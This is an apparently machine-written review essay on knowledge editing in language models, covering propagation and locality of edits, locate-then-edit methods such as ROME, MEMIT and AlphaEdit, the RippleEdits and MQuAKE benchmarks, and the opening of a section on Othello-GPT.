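# Do Compositional Internal World Models Make Knowledge Editing More Reliable?

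## What an edit should change, and why separate parts might help

Knowledge editing changes what a trained neural network has stored about a chosen fact without retraining the network from scratch. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn facts about people, firms and places from their training text. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive, so in about 2020 researchers began to build methods that change only a small part of the network.

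Edits fail in two ways. The model may adopt the new fact but not its consequences. For example, a model edited to place a company in Japan may still place its staff in France. The edit may also damage unrelated facts. Networks store many facts mixed together in the same numbers, and a network that represented the world in separate, recombinable parts might be easier to correct. But the two failures have different causes, and separating the parts directly addresses only one of them.

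### Propagation and locality

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) lists the usual tests of an edit: whether the model gives the new answer to a direct question, whether it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated knowledge stays the same. The last test measures locality, the share of unrelated facts that the edit leaves unchanged. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) use the example of an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. The model should then answer "baseball" to any wording of the question about Jordan, and still answer "basketball" for Kobe Bryant.

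None of this covers the consequences of an edit. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Cohen, Biran and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that a test of editing has to check both facts. An entailed fact is one that must change when the edited fact changes, given everything else held fixed. Propagation is the share of entailed facts that the edited model gets right.

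Many answers can depend on one fact. Suppose a firm in Lyon has 100 employees. A flat store keeps a separate entry for each employee's employer, city of work, country and local language, and for the firm's own city, country and language. A factored store keeps only the links from person to employer, employer to city, city to country and country to language. It has no entry for an employee's local language, so finding it means following four links, from the employee to the firm, then to Lyon, to France and to French.

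Suppose the firm moves to Osaka with all its staff. The flat store then has 303 outdated answers, covering the city, country and language of the firm and each of its 100 employees. In the factored store, only the link from the firm to its city is out of date, because the links from Osaka to Japan and from Japan to Japanese already exist. If an editor changes only the firm's city, that fact becomes correct in both stores. The other 302 answers are entailed facts, and propagation is 0 out of 302 in the flat store and 302 out of 302 in the factored one. Locality concerns everything else, such as the 100 answers about who employs whom and the fact that Lyon is in France.

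The drawback of the factored store is that one mistake can spoil many answers. If the editor writes Oslo into that link by mistake, the same 303 answers all become wrong, whereas the same mistake in one entry of the flat store spoils one answer. Editing the wrong link can also change facts that should stay the same. An editor that tried to put the firm in Japan by relinking Lyon to Japan would move every other firm in Lyon too. Cohen and colleagues call the number of facts that an edit affects the edit's severity, and observe that it varies a great deal. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France changes far more facts than giving the singer Prince a new sibling.

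The count of 303 is exact only because the example's rules are stipulated. When a real firm moves from France to Japan, many of its staff will presumably resign, and the edit "the firm is in Osaka" doesn't specify which ones. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) think such gaps are common. They give the example of an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. They trace the difficulty to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should take in new information, which has no generally accepted theory. A propagation score is therefore only as good as the list of entailed facts it is based on, which is a reason to study editing in small artificial worlds where that list is beyond dispute.

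The term "ripple effect" has two opposite meanings in the literature. Cohen and colleagues use it for the further facts that ought to change after an edit, so a good editor produces the whole effect. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) use it for unintended changes, which a good editor avoids. *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes beneficial from harmful ripple effects, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes positive from negative ones. *RippleBench* (2025) defines the effect neutrally, as the average change in knowledge at each distance from the target. A claim that an editor reduces ripple effects may therefore mean that it works well or badly, depending on the definition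 used.

### What it means for a network to have parts

People put the links in a database. Whether a neural network has anything comparable is an empirical question, and it helps to distinguish the network's weights from its activations. The weights are numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are numbers that the network computes for each input, layer by layer, and together they make up its internal state.

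An internal world model is a network's representation of the state or structure of what its data describe, which the network uses to produce its outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a testable version of this definition. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function of its internal state returns the position that a simple description of the room would give. Researchers usually find such a function by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the internal state.

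Two conditions keep the definition from being trivial. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the camera image. It counts as causal only if the network's output depends on it, which researchers can test by intervening on the representation and observing the output. Li and colleagues do not accept good performance as a substitute for meeting these conditions. A lookup table from move sequences to boards would predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. The flat store in the Lyon example is also a lookup table.

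An activation edit changes a network's internal state during one run and has no effect after that run ends. A weight edit changes the weights learned in training, so it applies to every later input. Activation edits give good evidence about what a network uses, but a lasting correction requires a weight edit. Success with one kind of edit does not guarantee success with the other.

A network can have a world model in this sense without representing the parts of the world separately. In a factored representation, independent parts of the world occupy separate subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions in the space of activations, so one part can change while the others stay fixed. In an entangled representation, different facts share directions or weights, so changing one changes the others. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says that when the state is entangled, intervening on a single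 action can cause changes across the whole internal state, and that training for accurate prediction often fails to produce a modular state. *BRICKS-WM* (2026) separates the parts by design, with one subspace for an agent, another for the background, and a narrow interface between them. Both works are about simulating environments. The same reasoning plausibly applies to facts in a language model, but that is a hypothesis.

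### How locate-then-edit methods write a fact

The most common editors in this field are locate-then-edit methods, which pick a layer that seems to store a fact and rewrite its weights by a formula. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately. The paper proposed that a feed-forward layer works as a memory. Its first weight matrix compares the input with many stored patterns, called keys, and its second adds up output vectors, called values, each in proportion to how strongly its key matches the input. Annotators found a recognisable pattern for all 160 keys sampled. But even in this early account, an answer is a sum of many entries.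 A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this picture to build an editor called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. To find the right layer, they ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise on the subject's name so that it lost the answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, restoring middle feed-forward layers at the last piece of the subject's name had a large effect. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of such a layer as a linear memory that maps a key k, which encodes the subject, to a value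 Wk, which encodes what the layer contributes about the subject.

The edit then takes three steps. The key kₑ for the subject is an average over about 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. For the value vₑ, an optimiser searches for the vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's own output, with a penalty for changing what sort of thing the subject is. Up to this point the method has made only activation edits. The last step writes the pair into the weights:

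W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

The difference vₑ − Wkₑ is the desired output minus the layer's current output. C is the covariance of the layer's keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions common among other keys. The update is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The new matrix maps kₑ exactly to vₑ and, among all matrices that do so, disturbs the stored pairs least, as measured by squared error.

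ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, writes thousands. It stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the gaps into a matrix R, and solves for one change to the layer:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ represents the old keys, scaled by a multiplier that sets their weight relative to the new ones. ROME imposed an exact constraint, but MEMIT trades off old facts against new ones, so it may not fit either set perfectly. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six in the model GPT-J, and assigns each layer a share of the remaining gap.

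*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the compromise with a strict constraint. It takes the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that those keys hardly use, and builds a projection P that confines every change to those directions. Since PK₀ = 0, a change of the form ΔP gives ΔPK₀ = 0, and the layer returns the same values for the sampled facts as before. An extra term in the objective protects earlier edits.

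The guarantee depends on the sample and the cut-off, because in practice every direction is used at least slightly and the method has to treat small use as none. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the score for neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89 to 68 percent. With MEMIT it fell to 52 percent, so the projection helps a good deal but still leaves substantial disturbance. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same result as the 68 percent, and found that performance held up until about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

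### What overlapping keys do to each other

A stripped-down version of ROME's formula shows where the damage comes from. Let C be the identity matrix and let every key have length one. The update becomes

W′ = W + (vₑ − Wkₑ)kₑᵀ

and the output for any other key k becomes

W′k = Wk + (vₑ − Wkₑ)(kₑᵀk)

The edit changes the output for the second key by the same amount multiplied by kₑᵀk, the overlap between the two keys (the cosine of the angle between them). If the overlap is 0.5, an edit that adds (4, −2) to the output for the edited key adds (2, −1) to the output for the other. If the keys are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the second key's output doesn't change.

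In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case, which includes the covariance C. The share that a second key receives is then kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ, and these contributions add up over a series of edits. The share is zero only when the keys are perpendicular after rescaling by C. They measured this overlap in several families of language models and found it in every layer of every model. Most pairs were close to zero, but a long tail of pairs was far from it. Larger models had less overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model holds many more facts than that.

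Hu and colleagues call this the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. That is a bit strong, because their derivation covers only the output of a single matrix, and many more layers process that output before the model answers. But the prediction does seem to hold in whole models. Baser and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal states were for pairs of facts, then edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the edit disturbed the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was between about 0.70 and 0.92. They had picked the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to raise a correlation, so random pairs might give a lower one.

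### Why separation is not enough

Suppose a layer held the flat store under ideal conditions, with each of its 403 answers under its own key and all the keys at right angles to each other. By the calculation above, changing the firm's city to Osaka would then change no other answer. The edit would have perfect locality but no propagation, because the 302 answers that are now outdated are as well protected as the 100 answers about who employs whom. If the employees' keys were in the sample that AlphaEdit protects, its projection would make this worse by holding the old answers in place.

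Overlap between entries would not reliably carry an edit through to its consequences. It would add some fraction of the vector that turns Lyon into Osaka to an employee's entries, including the one about language, where that vector may be of no use. Consequences follow reliably only if the network computes the other answers from the item that the edit changed. Storing items separately does not guarantee this, and a network could also compute answers this way without separate storage.

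| How the store holds its answers | Entailed answers after an edit | Unrelated answers after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer separately, keys at right angles | stay as they were | stay as they were |
| Each answer separately, keys overlapping | shift by some fraction, not necessarily to the right answer | shift by some fraction |
| Computed from links, links at right angles | follow the edit | stay as they were |
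| Computed from links, links overlapping | follow, if the other links on the way survive | shift by some fraction |

Real language models do not fit neatly into any row. Huang and colleagues tested five editors on GPT-J and looked for what correlated with their failures. On average, the editors got about 63 percent of entailed facts right and damaged about 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more often when their keys were close to the edited one, as the calculation predicts. For entailed facts, moderately close keys were associated with better propagation, but very close keys could make it worse when the neighbouring facts needed different new answers. Facts that training had tied together in the weights also tended to propagate better under most of the editors, so entanglement may spread some wanted changes as well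 as unwanted ones. As Huang and colleagues say, these are correlations. They don't show whether the tied facts change together because the model computes one from the other or only because they share weights.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in work on editing. On benchmarks such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE, edited models often get the consequences of an edit wrong. The paper links failures of generalization to requiring the edit itself to change the answer to every related question directly. It proposes editing only the one fact and relying on the model's own ability to combine facts, which it reports observing in several models and with several editing methods. If that is right, how well an edit propagates depends at least as much on the model as on the editing method.

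### Four things called compositional

Papers in this area use "compositional" and "modular" for at least four different arrangements, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

*BRICKS-WM* uses a factored state, with separate subspaces for the agent and the background. This separation bears on locality, but it doesn't ensure that an edit also updates the facts that depend on the edited one. A network could hold a firm's city and its line of business in perfectly separate subspaces and, after an edit to the city, still have a stored, outdated answer for the language its employees hear at work.

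In an encoding with relational structure, relations can be inverted and chained, so some facts can be computed from others. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define a fact about a composite relation, such as "Alice's advisor's advisor is Carol", as one that holds when a path of single facts leads from Alice to Carol. Edits need this structure to propagate, though an edit can also damage the learned geometry that such computations rely on. Inversion is a separate requirement. Meng and colleagues report that ROME edits facts in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, and a user who wants to change both has to make two edits.

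The reliability of an edit may also depend on whether the network reuses one representation of an entity across contexts. It might use the same vector for Osaka whether the question concerns a firm's address, a person's birthplace or a stop on a railway line, or it might build a different vector each time. If the vectors differ, a fact that an editor writes under one may not be retrieved under the others. RippleEdits includes a simple check of this kind, which tests whether an edit about Prince also holds for Prince Roger Nelson. ROME's averaging over random texts gives some protection against changes in the preceding words, but all of those texts contain the subject's name, and a question may refer to the subject without naming it.

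Finally, storage can be separate from the rest of the network, in a database, a list of edits or a set of added weights. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe one such system, SERAC, which routes the rewritten facts through different weights and so leaves the original ones unmodified. Separate storage does not itself link related facts, however, so an outside database that kept the Lyon firm's records in flat form would still need 303 corrections.

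## RippleEdits and MQuAKE: edits whose consequences do not follow

Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits (Cohen et al.) and MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu et al.), test whether a language model's answers reflect the consequences of an edit. RippleEdits covers several kinds of fact closely related to the edited one, while MQuAKE uses questions that require chaining two to four facts. The editing methods available at the time usually changed the chosen fact but often got its consequences wrong. Scores have since risen, but at least some of the gain comes from methods that write the consequences into the model as further edits rather than relying on the model to infer them.

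### Six tests around one edit

RippleEdits draws on Wikidata, a public database that records facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Half of its 4,000 edits are real facts that entered or changed in Wikidata after July 2022, so older models should not have known them. The other half are false facts about 1,000 randomly sampled subjects and 1,000 popular ones. Cohen and colleagues made these by replacing the true object with another of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. They wrote sentence templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program used these to generate an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit, depending on the subset.

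One of their examples gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table follows that edit through all six criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The list now includes Carminowe's |
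| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The list now includes Carminowe, since Prince is the founder |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | The list now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

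The first four criteria measure propagation. Preservation and relation specificity measure locality, but only for facts about the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not test whether an edit to the capital of France has changed the population of Poland.

RippleEdits makes two checks before scoring an edit. The edited model must give the new answer to the direct question, since otherwise a failed edit would count as failed propagation. The unedited model must also be able to recall the facts that a test relies on. For example, if an edit gives someone a new parent, the unedited model must be able to name that parent's children before the edited model is tested on the person's new siblings.

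These checks are sensible, but they mean that each model is tested on a different set of questions. For the recent facts, 29 percent of the test questions remained for GPT-2 and 55 percent for GPT-3. For popular subjects, the shares were 71 and 94 percent. A model with more factual knowledge is therefore tested on more questions, and probably more obscure ones, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

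Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND uses a second network to turn ordinary training gradients into small weight changes. Averaged over the six criteria, accuracy was between 38 and 66 percent. Subject aliasing raised that average, since accuracy on it never fell below 86.8 percent. Accuracy on logical generalization varied much more. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has many more facts that depend on the edited one.

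The best results came from a method that doesn't change the weights. Cohen and colleagues began each question with a sentence that stated the new fact after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in its input. This suggests that the failures come more from how a weight edit stores a fact than from limits in the model's ability to reason from one.

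Cohen and colleagues sorted samples of 200 failures by type and found that, after a ROME edit, the model gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it produced another wrong answer, unrelated text or something like "unknown", so the edit had disturbed the related facts without updating them. These failures don't look like those of a simple flat store, where separate entries and orthogonal keys would leave every outdated answer in place.

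### Chains of facts

A case in MQuAKE is a chain of facts in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. In one example, the creator of the film WALL-E is Andrew Stanton, Stanton's employer is Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters are in Emeryville. Two edits change the film's creator to James Watt and the location of the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The fact that links these edits, that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, is already in the model. The question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and the answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing.

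Zhong and colleagues built 9,218 such cases with invented edits, and ran their experiments on a subset of 3,000. Another 1,868 cases use real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as a new head of government, with one edit each. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They then tested several editors on GPT-J, with these results on the invented edits, in percent:

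| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every link recalled | Chain questions answered | Chain questions answered with steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a MEMIT edit, GPT-J could recall every link in 91 percent of cases but answer the whole question in only 7 percent. This is strong evidence that the edits did not propagate. However, GPT-J was already poor at combining facts. Before editing, it knew every link but answered only 40.5 percent of the questions, so the 7 percent should be compared with that figure rather than with 100 percent.

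In the last column, writing out the intermediate steps made no difference for the unedited model but raised ROME from 7.4 to 19.9 percent. A model that has just written "the creator of WALL-E is James Watt" can look up the next fact much as it would for a direct question, which is the situation the editors optimise for. When it answers without writing out the steps, it often cannot use the edited fact, for reasons discussed in the section on two-step questions.

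The edit's position in the chain may also matter. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) splits a selection of two-step questions into 240 with the edit in the first step and 359 with the edit in the second. This split matches the two compositionality criteria of RippleEdits. If the first fact changes, the model has to recall something it already knew about a new bridge entity (the middle item, which the question never names). If the second fact changes, the bridge entity is the subject of the edit. ROME stores each edited fact under its subject's name, so questions with the edit in the second step look like the harder test of its edits.

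Each MQuAKE case has three wordings of its question, and Zhong and colleagues count the case as correct if the model answers any one of them correctly. A model that answered exactly one wording correctly in every case would score 100 percent with two thirds of its answers wrong. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) counts correct cases and correct questions separately. Zhong and colleagues also revised the 3,000-case subset in September 2024 to remove conflicts between its facts, so scores on the old and new versions cover somewhat different material.

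Half of the edits in RippleEdits and most of those in MQuAKE also insert false claims. Hase and colleagues point to earlier evidence that putting a falsehood into a model is easier than correcting a mistake. If so, these scores may overstate how well editing methods correct mistakes, which is a large part of what people want them for.

### Writing the consequences in

One response to these failures is to work out the entailed facts in advance and edit them too. *ChainEdit* does this with logical rules mined from Wikidata. For each relation in RippleEdits, it samples 10,000 pairs of items joined by that relation, then looks for inverse relations and for paths of two or three other relations that often join the same pairs. This produced 3,120 candidate rules, and a language model then judged which hold generally.

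Suppose someone edits the model so that Alice's father is Carol. Under one rule, a person's mother is their father's spouse. ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets the answer "Mary", and uses an ordinary editor such as MEMIT to write into the weights that Alice's father is Carol and her mother is Mary.

With MEMIT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the added edits raised logical generalization, the category they target, from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. The paper's combined score for the two compositionality criteria rose only from 34.3 to 37.4 percent. The success rate of the edits themselves fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, which the paper attributes to MEMIT's trouble with several edits to the same subject. Other editors showed broader gains. With a form of fine-tuning, for example, the combined compositionality score rose from 33.4 to 47.2 percent.

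This is real progress for knowledge editing, but it treats the model as a flat store of facts. The relational structure is in the list of rules, outside the network. The model supplies Carol's spouse once, during the edit, and Alice's mother is then a separate entry. If the model was wrong about the spouse, both entries are now wrong, and correcting one may not correct the other. The rule is also usually but not always true, since a father's spouse may be a stepmother.

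Huang and colleagues go a step further and choose the new contents of all these entries together. Their editor collects the facts that should change along with the edit, plus nearby facts that should stay the same. For each fact i to be changed it then looks for a value vᵢ to write under the key kᵢ, by minimising

L = Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term pushes each value to produce its new answer oᵢ*. The second keeps each value close to Wkᵢ, the current output of layer W, and does so more strongly when dᵢ is large. Here dᵢ is the greatest overlap between kᵢ and the key of any fact that should stay the same. In the third term, sᵢⱼ grows as two keys get closer, which pushes facts with similar keys toward similar values. This matters because a single matrix has to map every key to its value. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their new values are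 5 apart, the matrix has to stretch that difference fiftyfold, which is likely to change its outputs for many other keys.

A final check leaves the model unedited if the main edit, or more than one of its neighbours, still fails to produce the right answer. Otherwise AlphaEdit's projection writes the values into the weights. On Llama 3 the method reached 72.1 percent for logical generalization, against 63.1 for the best rival, and 72.4 percent for relation specificity, against 58.7, but it lost about three points of direct success. Removing the third term lowered logical generalization by 10.9 points, and removing the second lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points, so each term seems to work as designed. More than a quarter of the answers on each of these two criteria were still wrong.

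The two papers also show how much RippleEdits scores depend on the experimental setup. MEMIT on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scores 18.6 percent for logical generalization in *ChainEdit* and 58.3 percent in the work of Huang and colleagues. The method was the same, but Huang and colleagues gave every editor the neighbouring facts as extra edits. *ChainEdit* reports almost exactly that higher score for MEMIT when its own rules are switched on. *ChainEdit* also undoes each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let edits accumulate. Cohen and colleagues score only edits that took hold and facts the model knew. Comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons across papers, which these differences make close to meaningless.

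*ChainEdit* raises another problem with the benchmark. For example, a test might ask where a graduate of some university is, with an answer key that takes the university's city from Wikidata. A model that has stored a different city for the university can reason correctly from the edit and still fail. The paper proposes dropping such questions, rebuilding the answer from the model's stored facts, or putting the missing fact in the prompt.

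Edits can also spread too far. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts in a hierarchy, from broad ones (what the DNA double helix is) to specific ones (when scientists discovered it), and edited at each level. Edits tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the target was high in the hierarchy. An editing method could score well on propagation by spreading every change widely, so its propagation score has to be reported with a locality score from the same edits.

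### When the old fact survives

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that an edit may pass the direct question without having replaced the old fact, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. They edited a model so that the president of the United States was Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden, and it completed the sentence "The President of the United States is" correctly. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same sentence, the model completed it with Biden again. They call this superficial editing.

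Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of text in front of the sentence: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, every edit in one test set passed the direct question, but 72.5 percent went back to the old answer after the Wikipedia summary. With MEMIT, 52.8 percent did. They built the test set from cases that had shown the problem, so these rates don't estimate how common it is. The rates do show that an edited model can answer every direct question correctly and still often go back to the old answer when other text comes first.

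Xie and colleagues traced the effect to two places by swapping internal states between runs with and without the extra text. In the early layers, the extra text weakened the new answer at the last piece of the subject's name. In later layers, certain attention heads, the units that move information between words, carried the old answer to the position where the model predicts the next word. ROME and MEMIT rewrite feed-forward layers and leave those heads unchanged. Apparently the network stored the old fact in several places, and the edit reached only some of them. A factored store of the kind in the Lyon example has one entry per link, so an edit can't miss a second copy. Keeping a single copy of each fact is a separate requirement from being able to compute facts from one another, and these models seem not to meet it.

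Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested edited models differently, by having them choose between the old answer and the new one. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer unprompted but then doesn't choose it. Before any editing, Llama 3 chose the new answer in 33.7 percent of cases. Editing with AlphaEdit raised this to 79.4 percent. Two other recent editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, raised it to only 41.9 and 37.3 percent, although the same models had written the new answer in 72.5 and 58.5 percent of cases.

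They also edited the same facts three times, first to one answer, then to another, then back to the first. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current target in 79.4 percent of cases after the first edit, 56.6 percent after the second, and 56.8 percent after the third. Repeating the first edit did not restore its original effect, so part of the second edit must have remained.

AlphaEdit does well here but did poorly with Xie and colleagues, and the context probably explains the difference. When Gu and colleagues added a passage that supported the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new one only 5.9 percent of the time. That is hard to call a failure of editing, since a model may be right to rely on a passage that contradicts what it has stored. The question about Biden is better evidence because it contains no claim.

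The way a benchmark scores the direct question can also hide problems. Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit succeeded 96 percent of the time when the test supplied the correct earlier parts of each answer, but only 78 percent when the model had to write the answer unaided. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that write by filling in blanks. Edits worked when the answer was a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit, but degraded sharply when the answer was longer. CounterFact, a standard editing benchmark, would hardly show this difference, because Park and Jo found that about 98 percent of its target answers were a single token for one model.

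### When the right consequences are undecided

A more basic objection is the one that Hase and colleagues illustrate with Obama and Trudeau: an edit often doesn't determine what else should change. The Lyon firm, with the 403 answers that a flat store holds about it and its staff, shows how far the possibilities can diverge. Suppose someone edits a derived fact, so that one employee's local language is now Japanese instead of French. At least four changes to the links would explain it:

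| What changed | Answers that change, out of 403 |
|---|---|
| The employee now works for a firm in Osaka | 4 |
| The firm has moved to Osaka | 303 |
| Lyon now belongs to Japan | 202 |
| The language of France is now Japanese | 101 |

All four make the edited fact true, but they differ in nearly everything else. Computing a propagation score for this edit requires choosing one of them first. Common sense favours the new job, but turning that preference into a rule is difficult. Hase and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Lewis's proposal to pick the possible world most similar to the actual one, and note that for many changes it is unclear which world that is.

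Separate, recombinable parts don't solve this problem. If anything, they make it harder to ignore. In a flat store, an editor can overwrite the entry for the employee's language and leave the contradiction unresolved. The factored store has no such entry, so the editor has to decide which link to change.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish two demands on a believer. The first concerns how to move from old beliefs to new ones. They argue that this doesn't apply to an edited model, because an edit is made from outside and is not a response to evidence. The second is that beliefs held at the same time should be consistent. This does apply after an edit, whatever caused the change, provided that training has given the model the aim of being truthful. It therefore doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict text, as GPT-J was.

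With this distinction, part of the idea of testing consequences still holds. Any of the four explanations above would leave the model consistent, but overwriting the one answer while keeping all four links would not. A test can mark that inconsistency as a failure without deciding which explanation is right. Most propagation tests, however, require a specific consistent state as the correct result, and Hofweber and colleagues leave open which state that should be.

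Hase and colleagues built a world in which the right degree of belief can be calculated. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For instance, where a person had studied affected their probable occupation. A statistical model fitted to the same sentences gave the correct probabilities after each edit. Every edit succeeded, but when a dependent fact should have changed too, the edited model got it right 1 percent of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. This is almost exactly how a flat store with well-separated keys would behave, with good locality and practically no propagation.

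The standard in this experiment is open to question, though. In one example, the edit moves Grace Stone Coates to a different university, and the most likely occupation should change from Hollywood producer to politician. The statistical model infers the occupation from the university alone, so it disregards every training sentence that called Coates a producer. A reasonable person who had read those sentences might still believe them. The 1 percent shows that the language model did not infer occupations from universities after an edit, but it is less clear whether it should have.

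The objection does not apply to benchmark items in which the edit changes a basic link, the other links stay fixed, and the answer follows from the links with certainty. MQuAKE's chains are of this kind. If an edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, then the employer of WALL-E's creator is James Watt's employer, because of what the words mean. The case lists every link it holds fixed, so the answer is settled. The real Watt died in 1819, and a Watt who made a film in 2008 would have had a different employer, but changing his employer would be a further edit.

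In RippleEdits, the two compositionality criteria and subject aliasing avoid the problem for the same reason, as does the part of logical generalization that only reverses a relation. Other rules are less certain. Cohen and colleagues mention that moving Lionel Messi to a new team may change both his league and his country of residence. The team determines the league, but the country is only a good guess, since players can live across a border.

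Family relations are the worst case. *ChainEdit* gives the example of an edit that makes two people siblings. Siblings share a father, so either the first person's father becomes the second's or the other way round, depending on who adopted whom, but not both. The Prince example has the same flaw. Cohen and colleagues illustrate relation specificity by saying that a new sibling should leave Prince's mother unchanged. But one of the rules they describe for generating tests derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, and by that rule Prince's mother should now be Nicholas Carminowe's mother.

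## Othello-GPT: changing one square of an internal board

The rules of the board game Othello determine which moves are legal on any board, so they also determine how the legal moves should change when a disc changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the game to test whether a small language model has an internal board, and whether changing one square of that board correctly changes the model's predictions. The predictions changed correctly in nearly every case, but the researchers edited the model's activations and made no lasting changes to its weights.

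### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight, unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change many squares, and a list of moves doesn't record which ones.

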